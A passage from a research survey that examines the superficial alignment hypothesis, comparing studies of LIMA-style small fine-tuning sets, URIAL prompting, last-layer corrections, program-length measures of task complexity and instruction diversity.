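*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), first released in May 2023, the same month as LIMA, was an early warning about preference tests. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues collected nearly 90,000 ChatGPT conversations and answers, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of this data. The prompts were very diverse. On a measure of shared wording, each prompt overlapped with its closest match in the dataset by 8% on average, compared with 61% for Super-NaturalInstructions.

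Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, counting ties as LIMA's headline figures do. But the imitation models scored no better than plain LLaMA, and sometimes worse, on benchmarks of academic knowledge, factual recall, code and mathematics, however much data they trained on.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA without fine-tuning also gave a list 13% of the time and the fine-tuned model 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of LLaMA's answers and 98% of the fine-tuned model's. In one example, the fine-tuned model explains the difference between two reinforcement learning algorithms. Its answer has the same structure as ChatGPT's, with an overview, a numbered list of differences and a summary, but the content is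 wrong.

A narrower dataset did raise accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 examples in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions. Training on these examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 27%, while training on the broad dataset lowered it to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. Answer format may explain part of both changes. The benchmark is scored by exact match, so a correct answer inside a chatty sentence can count as wrong, and the narrow dataset could have taught the model to answer briefly.

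Gudibande and colleagues concluded that capabilities come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches a model to draw on them. This is close to LIMA's superficial alignment hypothesis. But they also found that crowd workers can miss large differences in accuracy, which weakens LIMA's main evidence for the hypothesis, since it too came from crowd workers comparing pairs of answers.

Jha, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *LIMIT*, ran both kinds of test on LIMA's data. They fine-tuned two open models from the company MosaicML, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples. For comparison, they used MosaicML's "Instruct" datasets, which have 59,300 examples for the smaller model and 56,200 for the larger. These datasets contain mostly short questions and answers, along with reading comprehension and, in the larger model's set, mathematics.

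On a suite of 34 benchmarks, LIMA's data improved both MPT-7B and MPT-30B, but the Instruct data improved them more. The number of examples didn't explain the difference, since a random 5,000 Instruct examples did as well as the full set for MPT-7B, and a random 1,000 did as well for MPT-30B. This supports LIMA's claim that a small dataset can be enough, though these examples were chosen at random rather than curated.

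The ranking reversed when GPT-4 compared the models' answers to LIMA's 300 test prompts. It preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to the one trained on the full Instruct set in 60.7% of cases, and to the one trained on 1,000 Instruct examples in 79.5%. At 7B, the LIMA-trained model's lead over the full-set model was small enough to be due to chance. LIMA's test prompts favoured the models trained on LIMA, but GPT-4 also preferred those models on prompts from the Instruct test set. Jha and colleagues noticed that the LIMA-trained models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, but did not measure how much length affected GPT-4's verdicts.

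Jha and colleagues concluded that a dataset's composition matters but its size does not. Their figures support this only for the benchmarks. In comparisons with the LIMA-trained 30B model, the Instruct model trained on 1,000 examples won 20.5% of the time, and the one trained on all 56,200 won 39.3%. The additional examples nearly doubled the win rate, but each model was trained only once, so the size of this effect is somewhat uncertain.

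Models trained on LIMA plus the small Instruct subset came close to the full-set models on the benchmarks. GPT-4 preferred the mixture to LIMA alone in 65.1% of cases at 7B and in 46.7%, roughly a tie, at 30B. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to do well on both the benchmarks and the GPT-4 comparison, provided they covered what each one tested.

### More examples of one task

Many of the benchmarks in *LIMIT* ask for short answers, and a model may do well on them with little beyond what it learned in pretraining. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx instead asked models to write out their solutions, without examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on one task at a time. For each task, they increased the training set in steps from 100 examples to 10,000, or to all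 the available data if there was less.

In every case, accuracy P (in percent) roughly followed a power law in the number of examples D:

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. The fitted accuracy is 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Multiplying the data by ten multiplies the fitted accuracy by 10^(1/*b*), or about 1.35. The table gives the same calculation for the smaller models on all the tasks.

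| Training data | Test | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (7,500 examples) | School mathematics | +35% | +59% | +52% |
| SubQA (2,700) | Questions that need two facts | +34% | +35% | +28% |
| StarCoder Self-Align (10,000) | Writing code | +10% | +14% | +38% |
| Conifer (5,000) | Obeying explicit constraints | +21% | +28% | +26% |
| Dolly (15,000) | Obeying explicit constraints | +12% | +16% | +17% |

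These are relative gains, so +35% takes a score of 36% to about 48%. More coding examples hardly helped Llama-3 8B, whose fitted score was already 33% after 100 examples, but they helped Llama-2 7B, which started at about 8%, much more. The last two rows use the same test, and Conifer gave larger gains than Dolly. Conifer's prompts contain many constraints like those in the test, while Dolly's are plain questions such as how to start running. Data coverage probably explains much of the difference, although Raghavendra and colleagues also consider Dolly's quality lower for this purpose.

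A power law with these exponents means strongly diminishing returns. Llama-3 8B gained about 12 points on GSM8K when the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, and about 14 more from the next 6,500. The law can't hold indefinitely, since it would put accuracy above 100% at about 280,000 examples. Each curve has only a handful of dataset sizes, so another slowly rising function might fit as well. Still, performance on these tasks had not levelled off at 1,000 examples.

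The results also confirm how much the base model matters. Models that did better on a task with little data stayed ahead as the data increased. On GSM8K, Llama-3 70B started well ahead of the 8B model and gained about 32 points between 100 and 7,500 examples, compared with about 28 for the 8B model. To check whether the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, Raghavendra and colleagues also tested Llama-3 8B on GSM1k, a newly written set of similar problems. Its scores there also rose with more training data.

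### LIMA's examples against the benchmark's own

Raghavendra and colleagues then trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with versions trained on 1,000 examples of the task itself. They also gave GPT-4o the instructions from LIMA's evaluation and had it choose between the models' answers to the test questions.

| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | Judge prefers LIMA-trained | Judge prefers task-trained | Neither |
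|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On GSM8K, the judge, GPT-4o, overwhelmingly preferred the LIMA-trained model to the more accurate task-trained model. The LIMA-trained model got only 14.7% of questions right, so if GPT-4o saw the same answers that the benchmark scored, it preferred an answer scored as wrong on at least 70% of all questions. In many of those cases, both answers may have been wrong. But the task-trained model must have been right where the LIMA-trained model was wrong on at least 31.8% of questions. Even if all the ties, all the task-trained model's wins and the 1.2% of cases missing from the reported shares fell among those questions, GPT-4o would still have chosen a wrong answer over a right one on about one in six of all questions.

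The style of the answers is a likely reason the judge and the benchmark disagreed on GSM8K. Its training solutions consist of terse sub-questions and calculations, followed by hash signs and a number, so they look little like a helpful assistant's answers. On SubQA, the judge agreed with the benchmark and favoured the task-trained model. SubQA's training answers open with a statement that the solution will go step by step and end in a full sentence, which may have made them look better. GPT-4o may also detect wrong facts more easily than faulty calculations. Raghavendra and colleagues did not test either explanation. Win rates can't stand in for accuracy, because whether the two agree may depend on the task.

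The gap in accuracy is harder to interpret. The task-trained models were trained on examples from the same datasets as the test questions, so they learned the types of problem, how to break them into steps and how to present the result. If the scorer looked for the hash signs, it would also have marked down correct answers from the LIMA-trained model, which was not trained on that format.

A model may already have an ability even if it scores low before task training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) adapted OLMo3-32B to score 72.2% on GSM8K, where unadapted models scored 30% or less.

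The comparison shows that 1,000 general examples are a poor substitute for 1,000 examples that match the benchmark when the goal is a high score on it. It doesn't show that LIMA's data is worse than other general-purpose data, or that the GSM8K-trained model would make a better assistant. Raghavendra and colleagues say they don't know how training for one task affects the others. A fairer comparison would use 1,000 mathematics problems from an unrelated source, with solutions in LIMA's style.

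### Format errors and reasoning errors

To separate format from ability, Raghavendra and colleagues examined the mistakes of Llama-3 models before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full training set. They used separate GPT-4o prompts to check whether each wrong answer broke the expected format and whether its reasoning was faulty. For mathematics, they also checked for calculation errors. One answer could count in several categories.

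Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and calculation kept falling with more data. This is better evidence against a purely stylistic account than the comparison with LIMA's data, because all the fine-tuned models had been trained on the benchmark's format. If fine-tuning improved only format, accuracy should have levelled off along with the format errors.

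Raghavendra and colleagues also make a weaker, statistical argument. For Llama-3 8B on mathematics, the number of reasoning errors correlated with the total number of mistakes with an r² of 0.98, compared with 0.93 for format errors (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). On SubQA, the values were 0.99 for reasoning errors and 0.83 for format errors. But the correlations come from only four stages of training, and GPT-4o labeled only wrong answers. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem nearly always contains a mistake in reasoning or calculation, so reasoning errors would closely follow the total whatever the model had learned.

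It is also unclear whether the models learned to reason better or to use existing ability more reliably. For example, a model that solves a problem in one attempt out of ten before training and six out of ten afterwards has become more accurate, but it could already solve the problem. Measuring pass@K before and after training would help distinguish the two. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both possibilities, writing that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to models later trained with reinforcement learning. In its experiments with OLMo-2-1B, a minimal SFT stage was enough to teach the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved the reasoning.

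In a last experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tested new knowledge by collecting 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends, and writing two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other needed a second step, such as naming that artist's father. They then put the relevant event into the prompt, so the model only had to use it.

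Even so, the base model answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly. It answered 48% after fine-tuning on LIMA's data and 71% after fine-tuning on a version of SubQA. Neither dataset was meant to teach anything about the events, so the gains must come mostly from better use of the information. The gain from LIMA's data was 14 points, more than a third of the 37-point gain from SubQA. SubQA's additional gain could come from skill at two-step questions or from familiarity with the format, because SubQA again resembled the test. With 100 questions, each percentage could be off by as much as ten points.

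Fine-tuning could also add facts. When the researchers trained the base model on the events instead of showing them in the prompt, its score on the two-step questions rose from 12% to 37%. This contradicts the hypothesis as Raghavendra and colleagues state it, that a model's knowledge comes *entirely* from pretraining. Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and were describing what alignment usually does, so a result from a dataset written to teach new facts is weak evidence against their claim.

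### Longest responses and the choice of settings

When Zhao and colleagues compared LIMA's data with the 1,000 longest responses from Alpaca's, the result depended on the base model. With GPT-4 as judge, the results across five sets of prompts were:

| Base model | Longest responses better | Tie | LIMA better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.2% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
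| Llama-2 13B | 36.2% | 19.5% | 44.3% |

LIMA beat the 1,000 long responses on the largest of the three base models. The long responses outperformed LIMA on all three only after GPT-3.5 had rewritten them to improve their style and detail.

Zhao and colleagues tried to rule out the judge's preference for long answers as an explanation for their results. LIMA's training responses are about twice as long as the 1,000 longest from Alpaca, yet Llama-2 7B models trained on the two sets wrote answers of nearly the same length, averaging 212 tokens for LIMA and 225 for the Alpaca subset. Answer length therefore can't explain much of the difference between the two models. The researchers also forced models trained on the full Alpaca data to write at least 150 tokens, and GPT-4 still preferred the model trained on the long responses by 66% to 17%. In a smaller study that didn't include LIMA, people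 told to ignore length chose the long-response model over the full-data model in 71% of 425 comparisons.

The order was reversed on benchmarks, where LIMA's data raised Llama-2 7B's average on four tests from 53.1% to 55.9% and the longest Alpaca responses raised it to 54.1%. Most of LIMA's lead came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU stayed close to the base model's 46.6% with every dataset, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Zhao and colleagues left out GSM8K because all their models did so badly on it.

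Training settings can change the ranking too. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) found that researchers who trained Llama-2 7B on 1,000 examples had used from 3 to 15 passes over the data and batch sizes from 8 to 128, usually without giving a reason. Moon and colleagues picked two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes. They trained one model on LIMA and another on the longest Alpaca responses with each of the 16 combinations. GPT-4o then compared the models' responses to three sets of prompts.

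The long responses beat LIMA on all three sets with five of the combinations, LIMA won on all three with two, and the other nine had no consistent winner. A researcher who tested only one combination could therefore have published either conclusion. Some of the reversals may be due to chance, because Moon and colleagues report no repeated runs, but settings clearly matter. When two models were trained on the same LIMA data with different settings, one won on 146 of 180 prompts and lost on 27, a much wider margin than Zhao and colleagues found between LIMA and the long responses.

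Moon and colleagues recommend comparing datasets at the best settings found for each. For Llama-2 7B, these were 15 passes over the data with a batch size of 256. With those settings, the long responses were arguably better, in line with the original result. But the best settings differ between base models. In training on the long responses, one combination of settings beat the baseline settings 129 to 45 on Mistral 7B but lost to them 75 to 96 on Llama-2 7B.

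They also warn that three passes over the data, the most common choice, leave a model undertrained. That criticism applies less to studies with small batches, because each pass then includes more parameter updates. Three passes over 1,000 examples give 12 updates with a batch size of 256, but 375 with the batch size of 8 that Raghavendra and colleagues used. LIMA's original run had fewer than 500 updates. Undertraining is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the LIMA-trained model's 14.7% on GSM8K, though better settings might have raised the score.

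### Newer base models

No one appears to have repeated LIMA's full study, with human judges, on a large base model from 2025 or 2026. The closest study to a replication is *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025), in which Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues fine-tuned base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, including Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. They report results mainly for ten of these models, on 12 benchmarks including tests of mathematics, code and instruction following.

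LIMA had no substantial advantage over random samples of the same size from Alpaca and UltraChat, a large set of machine-written dialogues, and Alpaca and UltraChat improved results more consistently. This counts against the idea that careful curation makes 1,000 examples especially valuable, at least for these benchmarks. Most of them don't measure what LIMA's human judges assessed. Harada and colleagues looked for good training settings in preliminary experiments, but they did not tune them separately for each dataset as Moon and colleagues would advise.

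The same experiments support LIMA's claim that a small number of examples can be enough. Harada and colleagues trained three of the base models on 1,000 and on 20,000 examples, and the larger set brought no consistent gain in accuracy. This seems to conflict with the power law, which would predict an improvement of nearly half for Llama-3 8B on GSM8K from 20 times as much data. The results may differ because Raghavendra and colleagues always trained on data chosen for the test, whereas Harada and colleagues ran every model on all the benchmarks, most of which had little to do with its training data. When the training data did match the test, as in mathematics, Harada and colleagues also saw clear gains.

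The study found only a modest relationship between the length of the training texts and performance. The base model's perplexity on the data before training was a better predictor, and lower perplexity went with larger gains. Low perplexity means the model already assigned the text high probability, so this result fits the view that SFT mainly draws out what the model learned in pretraining.

Work from 2026 on newer models has mostly compared ways of choosing a subset. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B did better in pairwise comparisons after training on selected parts of two instruction datasets than after training on either dataset in full. *Follow the Features* (2026) compares 100 random examples with full datasets on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and scores each model by the harmonic mean of a benchmark score and a win rate. A model with 10%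 on the benchmark and a 60% win rate gets 17%, while one with 35% on both gets 35%, so a win rate raised by persuasive style can't make up for poor accuracy.

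## How much instruction tuning adds to a base model

LIMA's hypothesis implies that a base model already holds most of an assistant's behaviour. One way to check this is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it, token by token, as Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues did in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They had Llama-2-7B-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model, Llama-2-7B, the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

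The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Lin and colleagues called a token "shifted" if the base model ranked it below third. Across three pairs of models, two of them with assistants trained by SFT alone, only about 5–8% of tokens shifted. Many of these set the tone or organise the answer, such as "However", "Thank", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about the Chihuahua, the base model's first choices included the breed's name and the details of its size. The differences between the models shrank as an answer went on.

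This shows that a base model can continue an assistant's answer, which is easier than starting one. By the fiftieth token, it has 49 tokens of well-organised text to follow. Counting tokens also gives each one equal weight, though one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

### Prompting instead of training

Lin and colleagues then tried to get a base model to start such answers without changing its weights. Their method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens of text before every request, made up of general instructions and three example questions with carefully styled answers. The answers restate the question, list numbered points where that helps, and end with a friendly summary. In one example, the user asks how best to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer expresses sympathy, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

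GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a plain template, 3.18 with ordinary examples and 4.33 with URIAL, while the chat model averaged 4.47. With stronger base models, URIAL scored higher than the official assistants, with 4.63 versus 4.44 on Mistral 7B and 4.74 versus 4.67 on Llama-2 70B.

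With URIAL's three fixed examples, the factuality score of Llama-2-7B rose from 3.14 to 4.16, but those examples can hardly supply the facts for hundreds of unrelated questions. The base model may have already encoded the facts but answered badly without the examples, or the better style may have raised the judge's scores, as it raised crowd workers' ratings in Gudibande and colleagues' study. Lin and colleagues found URIAL weak at coding and mathematics and wrote that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

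URIAL did less well on other models and another benchmark. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Base model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, official assistant | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, official assistant |
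|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's first answers beat the official assistant's only with Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Its follow-up answers always scored lower, partly because its examples contain no follow-ups. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, well below the official assistant's 7.73.

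Part of URIAL's success came from its sampling settings. Its code always picks the most probable token and penalises repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The base model's score depended heavily on how random the sampling was, while the official assistant scored about the same at every setting. So fine-tuning, among other things, moves probability away from poor continuations, which makes even random samples usable.

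The official assistants had far more training data than URIAL has examples, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. On first answers, the two methods did about equally well with Mistral 7B v0.2 for up to 50 examples. With Llama-3.1 8B, prompting did better for 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompts. Fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups, even though the training data contained none, while long prompts lowered follow-up scores below those of the base model. The follow-up results suggest that fine-tuning does more than teach a model to copy the format of its examples.

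Removing the questions from URIAL's examples barely changed Mistral's first-answer score, which was 6.94 with the answers alone, but pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered it to 5.04. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) similarly reports that models fine-tuned only on responses, with no instructions, still learned to follow instructions, as did models fine-tuned on a single narrow task such as writing a poem for a title. The models trained only on responses must have learned in pretraining how requests relate to suitable answers.

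Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked whether a prompted base model can reproduce a particular assistant's answers in addition to its general quality. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of word stems they share by the number of distinct stems in the two answers combined. Two answers from Llama-2-7B-chat to the same question had an average similarity of 0.34 on 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data and 0.36 on 434 controversial questions.

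Lake and colleagues then tried a series of prompts on the base model. The most successful prompt gave three example questions, each followed by a summary of the chat model's answer and then the answer itself. It ended with the new question and a summary of the chat model's answer to it. With this prompt, the base model's similarity to the chat model reached 0.33 on the LIMA questions and 0.31 on the controversial ones. They concluded that alignment captures the useful part of a base model's behaviour without extending it.

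That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The base model's prompt includes a summary of the target answer, so the test shows that the model can expand a summary in the chat model's style, but not that it would have chosen the same content. The comparison also favours the base model, because its scores are for the closest of five samples, while the chat model's are averages over pairs of answers. Lake and colleagues note that they tested no model above 7 billion parameters, and that word overlap is an imperfect measure of similarity in meaning.

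### Changing only the last layer

A prompt may fail to bring out something the model can do, so the gap between URIAL and an assistant does not measure what training added. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the two parts directly. A language model's final layer multiplies an internal state by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score. They kept the rest of the base model fixed and learned a correction to this matrix, so that the scores became

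$$(W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

where f_b(x) is the base model's internal state for the text x. They trained the correction to match the chat model's next-token probabilities, minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. By their definition, whatever this correction can learn is superficial, because it changes only the choice of tokens and not how the model processes the text.

| Version of Llama 2 | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B | Harmful answers, 7B | Harmful answers, 13B |
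|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7% | 6.6% | 34% | 23% | 66% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA | 5.8% | 11.4% | 42% | 51% | 84% | 82% |
| URIAL | 4.9% | 17.7% | 41% | 50% | 7% | 5% |
| Last layer corrected | 14.0% | 22.6% | 66% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Chat | 23.0% | 32.4% | 68% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the corrected layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain on school mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. It also eliminated harmful answers, so safety training looks like the most superficial part of tuning. In a related experiment, further fine-tuning raised the 7B chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 96%, and a similar correction lowered it to 8%. In this test, LIMA's data made the 7B model more likely to comply with harmful requests, even though the data includes 13 refusals.

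An arithmetic problem shows what the correction missed. The corrected model worked through the cost of some pastries step by step, as the chat model did, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of the correct 694, which the chat model wrote. For the first digit of the sum, the base model assigned more probability to 8 and the chat model to 6, so one token decided whether the answer was right.

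The comparison with LIMA and URIAL is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained the correction on questions from the same four datasets they used for testing. Their definition is also questionable, since a change in an early layer could affect how a model uses its knowledge without adding any. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found evidence of this in six base models and their post-trained versions. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements were negated. Several base models still answered poorly when asked, and post-training fixed this.

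On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text, post-training made the answers worse on average, although the information was again present inside the models. In the two models with checkpoints from every stage, this change came during SFT and resulted from altered weights in the early layers. Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with LIMA's hypothesis in terms of how the models represent the text, but the results also show that such a change is not always confined to the last layer.

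### The shortest program that does the task

Tomás Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on where in the network a change occurs. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), they ask how long a computer program has to be to do a task well. A task T consists of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are problems and a correct answer scores 1. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches it:

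$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Solving 90% of the problems this way presumably takes a very long program, because it has to understand English, plan the steps and calculate. The second definition gives the program free access to a model's weights θ:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model contains about doing the task at that level. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues plot the best score they can reach at each program length, without setting a limit for "short" or a threshold for good performance.

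No procedure can compute these minimum lengths in general, so the team built actual programs and measured them. Each consists of a Python script and any data it needs, while standard software libraries count as free. The programs are of three kinds:

- *Compressed data.* The program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- *Adapter weights.* The program contains a small set of trained parameters, which it adds to the model's layers. These usually take 16 bits each, though one variant also learns how few parameters and bits it needs.
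- *Prompts.* The program contains a few examples, with or without an explanation of the task, and puts them before each test question.

The first and third kinds use the model itself to compress the text they store. A token to which the model gives a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The compressed size of a text is therefore its negative log-probability, which SFT also minimises on responses, so examples that are already likely under the base model take up very little space.

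Vergara-Browne and colleagues took SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B after the first stage of pretraining and tested them on GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as "use only lowercase". A 545-byte program took Olmo3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Most of that program is the Python script, since the scripts for prompting and for training on a few examples take up 463 and 354 bytes. The same model reached 78.4% with a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of one image from a standard collection, and much longer programs did not do substantially better.

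Similarly, in translation, a 499-byte program raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. On IFEval, the models needed larger programs, of a little over 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. In general, prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, compressed data among those of middle length, and adapters among the longest.

### Before and after post-training

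The team also compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. With random weights, no program got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. With pretrained weights, the best score was 67.6%, but it took a program of about 600 kilobytes. The best score on IFEval took about 3 megabytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed a program of 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%.

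The 151-kilobyte finding is consistent with this because it concerns a strong score for a larger model, and gaining a model's last few points can take a much longer program. After post-training, SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K rose to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little further difference for both models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible, and that post-training greatly reduces the additional information needed to reach it.

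At 16 bits per parameter, 6.2 gigabytes holds about 3.1 billion parameters, which is all of SmolLM3, so this program evidently replaces every weight in the model. But the researchers produced those weights by fine-tuning on a dataset that, by their own figures, takes up less than 4 megabytes. A program that contained the dataset and repeated the training run should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. The measurement is therefore not evidence that a pretrained model needs gigabytes of new information.

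The effect of post-training is also hard to isolate. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. They also ran the comparison on translation and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval. If the pretrained versions again come from the end of the first stage, the comparison also includes a middle stage, in which SmolLM3 trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens. Post-training here also involves far more data than a small SFT dataset, with 37.5 billion distinct tokens for SmolLM3.

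### What a short program leaves out

Every measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. A working program of 545 bytes proves that 545 bytes are enough, but failing to find a short program does not prove that the task needs a long one. The finding that little information can be enough is therefore much better supported than the finding that pretrained models need a lot to reach their best scores.

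The hypothesis also requires that a task be complex without the model, but the team has no good way to estimate the length of the shortest program that would solve it from scratch. Their experiments assume that no short program can solve school mathematics this way, which is plausible but unmeasured.

Program length also excludes the work of finding the program. The team drew on 395,000 examples for mathematics and tried many subsets, adapters and settings, but counted only the length of the finished programs. A developer still has to find the right examples, and needs data and tests to recognise them.

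For the same reason, the result doesn't show that any 1,000 examples will do. LIMA's training set has about 760,000 tokens, so at two or three bits per token it would compress to roughly 200 to 300 kilobytes, the same order of magnitude as the 151-kilobyte program. A set of 1,000 cake recipes might compress to about the same size, but we wouldn't expect it to teach a model mathematics. The fine-tuning examples in these experiments also came from the task being tested, and each program handled only one task. A general assistant has to handle thousands of kinds of request, and the experiments don't measure how program length grows with the number of tasks.

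Raghavendra and colleagues took the steady rise in accuracy with more task examples as evidence against the hypothesis. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that a task can need more information as the target score rises, even if a short program can reach a high score. Their measure allows for this by including the target score. Chen and colleagues argued that mathematics goes beyond superficial knowledge because changing the last layer was not enough. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that nothing justifies restricting "superficial" to the last layer, and that changing the last layer of Olmo3 7B produced programs that were neither short nor accurate.

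The second reply is convincing, and Laubrock's results support it. The first removes the apparent contradiction, but partly by making the hypothesis harder to refute. Without agreed values for a short program and a high score, critics can always call the program too long and supporters can lower the target. The first reply also doesn't explain Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that reasoning errors kept falling after format errors had levelled off, because a few hundred more examples add only kilobytes whether they teach the model a new skill or help it use an old one more reliably.

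Program length doesn't distinguish between these because it ignores computation. A program with the rules of chess and a procedure for learning by self-play is short, yet it can produce a strong player without a pretrained model if it runs long enough. By this measure chess is a simple task, even though the player acquires nearly all its skill while the program runs. Most of the ability in these experiments probably did come from the base model, but the evidence for this is that the fine-tuning runs were brief compared with pretraining, not that the program was short.

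## How many different instructions a model needs to follow new ones

With a fixed number of training examples, a developer can cover many instructions with a few examples each, or a few instructions with many examples each. LIMA's comparison of Stack Exchange with wikiHow couldn't show which is better, because the two sources differed in more than the variety of their prompts. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem by using an artificial task for which a program wrote every example. All the answers were correct and had the same form, so the researchers could change the number of instructions without changing the quality of the data. They later extended the work to programming in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), and to algebra and general-purpose assistants in *ONLY-IF* (2024).

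### Replacing part of a string

Each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another, and the model has to apply it once, at the leftmost match. For example, "replace *ab* with *c*" turns *cabab* into *ccab*.

Suppose this rule appears in the training data with many different inputs. A model that has memorised what to do when it sees this rule can correctly change a new input, such as *bbabca*, to *bbcca*. A new rule, such as "replace *ba* with *d*", is a harder test because the model has to read the rule, find *ba* in the input and put *d* in its place, turning *cabab* into *cadb*. Zhang and colleagues tested their models on 100,000 examples, all with new rules.

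The models were small versions of GPT-2 with six layers and roughly 5 million parameters, trained from random weights without pretraining. Each model was trained for 50 passes over a million examples. The total stayed fixed as the number of rules changed, so each rule would have 10,000 examples if there were 100 rules and ten if there were 100,000.

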